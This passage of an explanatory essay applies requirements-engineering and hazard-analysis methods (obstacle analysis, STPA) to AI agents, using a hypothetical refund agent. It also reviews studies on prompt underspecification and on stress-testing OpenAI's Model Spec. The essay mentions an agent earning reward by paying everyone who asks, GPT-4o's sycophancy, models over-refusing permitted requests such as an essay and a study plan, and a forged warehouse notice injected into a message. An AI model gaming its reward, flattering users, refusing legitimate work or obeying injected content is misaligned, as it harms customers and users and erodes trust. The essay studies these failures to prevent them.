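The sign ¬ means "not", so the obstacle O and the domain facts K together imply that the goal fails. O must also be consistent with K, since an event that cannot happen is no obstacle. To find obstacles, engineers negate the goal and work backwards through what they know of the domain until they reach conditions whose likelihood someone can judge. For the late review, van Lamsweerde and Letier's obstacles include a reviewer who has the deadline wrong, a lost request and a file that the reviewer cannot open.

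The method is most useful on the shop's training score. The score is based on the assumption that the agent decided correctly if nobody complained, so the analyst asks how a wrong decision could go without a complaint. A customer who receives money she had no right to has no reason to complain, and a customer who is wrongly refused may give up. Both are likely, and the first means that the agent can earn points by paying everyone who asks. The developers can therefore know that the score is misspecified before they train anything. For the GPT-4o update, the same question would have been when users might approve of an answer that doesn't help them, although flattery is easier to think of now than it was before the release.

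Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several ways to deal with an obstacle. Three of them would help the shop:

- Weaken the goal. The shop promises payment within five days unless the customer's bank rejects it.
- Give the task to someone else. A warehouse clerk who opens the box confirms the return, where the shop had relied on the carrier's scan.
- Add a goal that limits the damage. Staff review a random sample of closed cases, and the training score depends on their verdicts as well as on complaints.

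Van Lamsweerde and Letier want engineers to do this while writing requirements, because the boundary between the software and the world is usually fixed by the time programming starts. On Ariane 5, engineers working on the goals could have asked whether the alignment function should run in flight at all.

Obstacle analysis depends on the analyst's knowledge of the domain. An analyst can use logic to turn "the parcel contains the goods" into "the parcel does not contain the goods", but someone who knows the business has to point out that customers do post empty boxes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their techniques on a real safety-critical system whose failures others had already described in print, so hindsight may have influenced the results, a problem Johnson and Holloway warned about.

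### From unsafe commands to constraints

Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, starts from harms rather than goals. It follows from her accident model, in which, as Atherton explains, engineers ask which safety constraint did not hold, as well as which component broke. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shop, the losses are money paid to people who are not entitled to it and money withheld from people who are. Next, they list the commands each controller can give. The refund agent is a controller, and its most dangerous command is "pay". The analysts then go through four ways a command can be unsafe and write a constraint for each.

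| How the command could be unsafe | What the refund agent might do | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it should | Leave a valid request unanswered | A request that is five days old goes to a member of staff |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | Pay although the goods have not come back | The payment system rejects a refund without a warehouse receipt |
| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Pay before the customer's own payment has cleared | The payment system holds the refund until it has |
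| The controller goes on too long or stops too soon | Keep refunding instalments after the full price | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid |

The last step is to ask why the controller could give the unsafe command. Usually it has a false picture of the system it controls. The agent might treat the goods as returned because the customer wrote that they had been, or because a message contained a forged warehouse notice. Telling the agent to check more carefully would not rule this out, since it would still be judging the evidence itself. The constraint in the table works even when the agent is wrong, because the payment system enforces it. Dobbe recommended this remedy for AI in general.

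The method mostly finds missing requirements for the whole system, many of which concern what must not happen. Jahanian (2025), in *What was Said, What was not Said*, a practitioner's article about industrial plants, reports that safety specifications rarely contain such "negative" requirements. An engineer will write that a valve must close when tank pressure passes a limit, but seldom that no reset command may be sent while a pump is in emergency shutdown. One reason is that customers expect suppliers to know the possible faults from experience. If nobody writes down a negative requirement, people who check the system against its specification have no reason to look for a violation. Jahanian therefore recommends exploratory inspection and automatically generated tests in addition to the usual checks.

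A constraint simple enough for ordinary code to enforce will also block some legitimate cases. The warehouse will sometimes lose a parcel, and a customer who returned the goods will then get no refund. The constraint in the first row, which sends old requests to a person, limits this damage but does not remove it.

### Requirements that appear in use

Engineers will miss some requirements however careful their analysis. Of the Lutz and Mikulski studies discussed above, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004) gives the fullest account of how missing requirements come to light. It covers 463 problem reports from the testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers. Of the 218 that led to a change in the flight software, 46 (21%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. Most of these requirements came from subtle dependencies between parts of the software or between software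 and hardware. For instance, one component had to wait until a motor had finished its first movement.

They concluded that a project has to plan for requirements work throughout a system's life, and gave six guidelines. Three apply most directly to the refund agent.

One practice from requirements engineering is to study fault reports in which the software turned out to be right. A rover tester thought a data channel showed a counter's current value, but it showed the highest value so far. The reading did not drop after a reset, so the tester reported a fault. Lutz and Mikulski judged that 26 such misunderstandings from testing could recur in flight, where the consequences might be worse. A customer who reads "refund issued" as "the money is in your account" makes a similar mistake. If the shop files the customer's message under "no fault found", it loses the chance to change the wording.

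Another practice is to check similar systems for the same risks, since several of the reports described a risk that also applied to later spacecraft. A company that runs a refund agent and a booking agent on the same model could check each agent for faults found in the other.

Lutz and Mikulski also preferred to put a newly discovered requirement into the software rather than into a procedure for people to follow. Procedures are cheaper and avoid the risk of changing critical code, but some of the problems in flight arose because operators had not followed one. For the shop, an instruction in the agent's prompt is more like a procedure than like code, because the model will probably follow it but is not forced to.

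### How many rules a prompt can hold

Experiments on prompts show how much developers can rely on written instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, and measured how often the models' answers met the stated and unstated requirements.

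Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as putting a summary at the top, and 22.9% for requirements that applied only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather.

This matters for the methods described above because they mostly produce conditional rules. A model is unlikely to supply a rule like "If the payment system does not confirm, do not pay again" by itself. Developers who write prompts by trial and error tend to leave such rules out, since a few test conversations will seldom trigger the condition. They also include instructions for things the model does anyway. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them.

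Putting every requirement into the prompt does not ensure that a model meets them all. When a prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. If a model met each of 19 requirements 85% of the time and its lapses were independent, only about 5% of its answers would meet all 19. Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, so the true share is probably higher, but a shop should not expect every answer to meet a long list of requirements.

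Yang and colleagues had more success when a program searched for the best subset of requirements to include. The search improved the average rate by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, largely by leaving out what the model did anyway. But when developers moved to a newer version of a model, performance on 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. They therefore advise developers to keep a full list of requirements outside the prompt and test the model against all of it after every change.

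The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Language models did much of the scoring, although they agreed with people 95.6% of the time on a sample. In the three tasks the models only wrote text, whereas the refund agent could send payments. The researchers recommend structured safety engineering that anticipates problems, and point to work by Yining Hong and two colleagues on hazard analysis for systems with learned parts, but did not test this approach in their experiments.

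These results suggest dividing the refund agent's requirements among three places. The few constraints that prevent a serious loss belong in the payment system, the conditional rules that the model does not follow unprompted belong in the prompt, and the rest can stay on the list for testing.

### Searching a behaviour specification for conflicts

A behaviour specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec has to cover almost anything a user might ask, so no committee could check every pair of its principles for conflicts by hand. The closest thing to a requirements review of such a document is the automated search for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025).

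The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph claiming, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs. They also had the models write versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one value, which brought the total to more than 410,000 usable scenarios.

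Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered a varied set of about 300,000 of these scenarios. Another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

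Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. But five of the 12 models came from OpenAI, which had trained them to follow the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and had three models from different companies judge the five OpenAI models' answers against the Spec. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell.

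| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts when they read the cases. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either research or an attack, answering may violate the second principle and refusing may violate the first. The formula K, S ⊢ R guarantees nothing unless K and S are also consistent, and a specification S that contradicts itself in this way fails that condition.

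The search also found gaps in the document. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative. The judges passed every answer, and the document gave them no basis for preferring the helpful refusals.

But when all five models fail, the specification isn't always at fault. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues noted that, under the Model Spec, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and that it contains a similar example in which the model should comply. They saw a tension between this and the document's requirement of factual accuracy. The document could equally have been clear enough, and OpenAI could have trained all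 five models to be too cautious, which is closer to an implementation error. The models' agreement fits this explanation well, since unclear rules should lead to varied answers.

The rates also depend heavily on the judges. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. One case they disagreed about was whether a model should rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis for social media. One judge thought the user was free to transform her own family's text, and another thought a conscientious assistant should object. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as a sign that the wording is unclear, which is reasonable, although two people could read a clear rule and still differ over a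 case like this. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI's specification was the only detailed one that outsiders could test at the time.

The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to force a conflict. The study is better for finding flaws than for measuring how common they are. A shop could copy it on a small scale by inventing customers whose requests bring "keep the customer satisfied" into conflict with "never pay after 30 days", running the agent several times on each, and reading the cases where its decisions differ between runs.

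### Objections and replies

Some critics would say that these methods need a fixed domain and that a general-purpose model has none. The A320's engineers could list what they believed about landing gear, but nobody can list what must be true of the world for a chatbot's answers to help all its users. This seriously limits obstacle analysis, which draws on domain knowledge at every step. It matters less for a product built on such a model, since the refund agent has a domain even though the model inside it does not. For the general model, developers can still analyse particular hazards, such as a user in a mental health crisis, and search for conflicts as Zhang and colleagues did.

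Leveson had already given up on full completeness for ordinary software, writing that the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself. In her view, engineers need a specification that separates acceptable programs from unacceptable ones in the respects that matter, and for safety a hazard analysis can identify those respects. Some AI developers could meet that standard, provided they think of the right hazards.

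A better document doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI had a rule against flattery when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o, and in Zhang and colleagues' random scenarios at least one of OpenAI's models failed almost a quarter of the time. But a precise requirement has uses besides training. Testers can turn it into a release test, and programmers can build the most important constraints into the software around the model. Those outside constraints can also be flawed. Anthropic had fitted Claude Opus 4 with a separate filter against biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues found that the filter blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

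A written specification can also do harm if people trust it too much. Leveson describes experiments in which people who received an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who received none. In one, researchers deliberately left some causes out of diagrams of possible faults, and even experts who could be expected to know those causes overlooked them. A team with a long list of rules for its agent may likewise stop looking for missing rules. Lutz and Mikulski's advice to keep collecting requirements during use would partly remedy this.

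The case for these methods is weakest on whether any of them prevents accidents. Engineers used the completeness criteria on radar systems, on the Japanese module of a planned space station and in guidance for inspectors of medical devices. Leveson reports that they found the criteria very useful for finding important flaws but hard to apply as a checklist. This is user testimony with no comparison group. Atherton judged that fuller completeness checks could have caught the engine company's problems, but already knew what the problems were. Yang and colleagues made controlled comparisons, but they measured text quality. Zhang and colleagues tested no remedy.

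A fair test would be easier with AI agents than with spacecraft, because developers can run the same agent thousands of times. Two teams could write instructions and constraints for the refund agent, one using hazard analysis and the other its usual practice. A third group that had seen neither set could then design the test customers and count the wrong payments. If the first team's agent made fewer wrong payments, that would be better evidence for hazard analysis than a retrospective study, though only for refunds and the kinds of customer the third group thought of.
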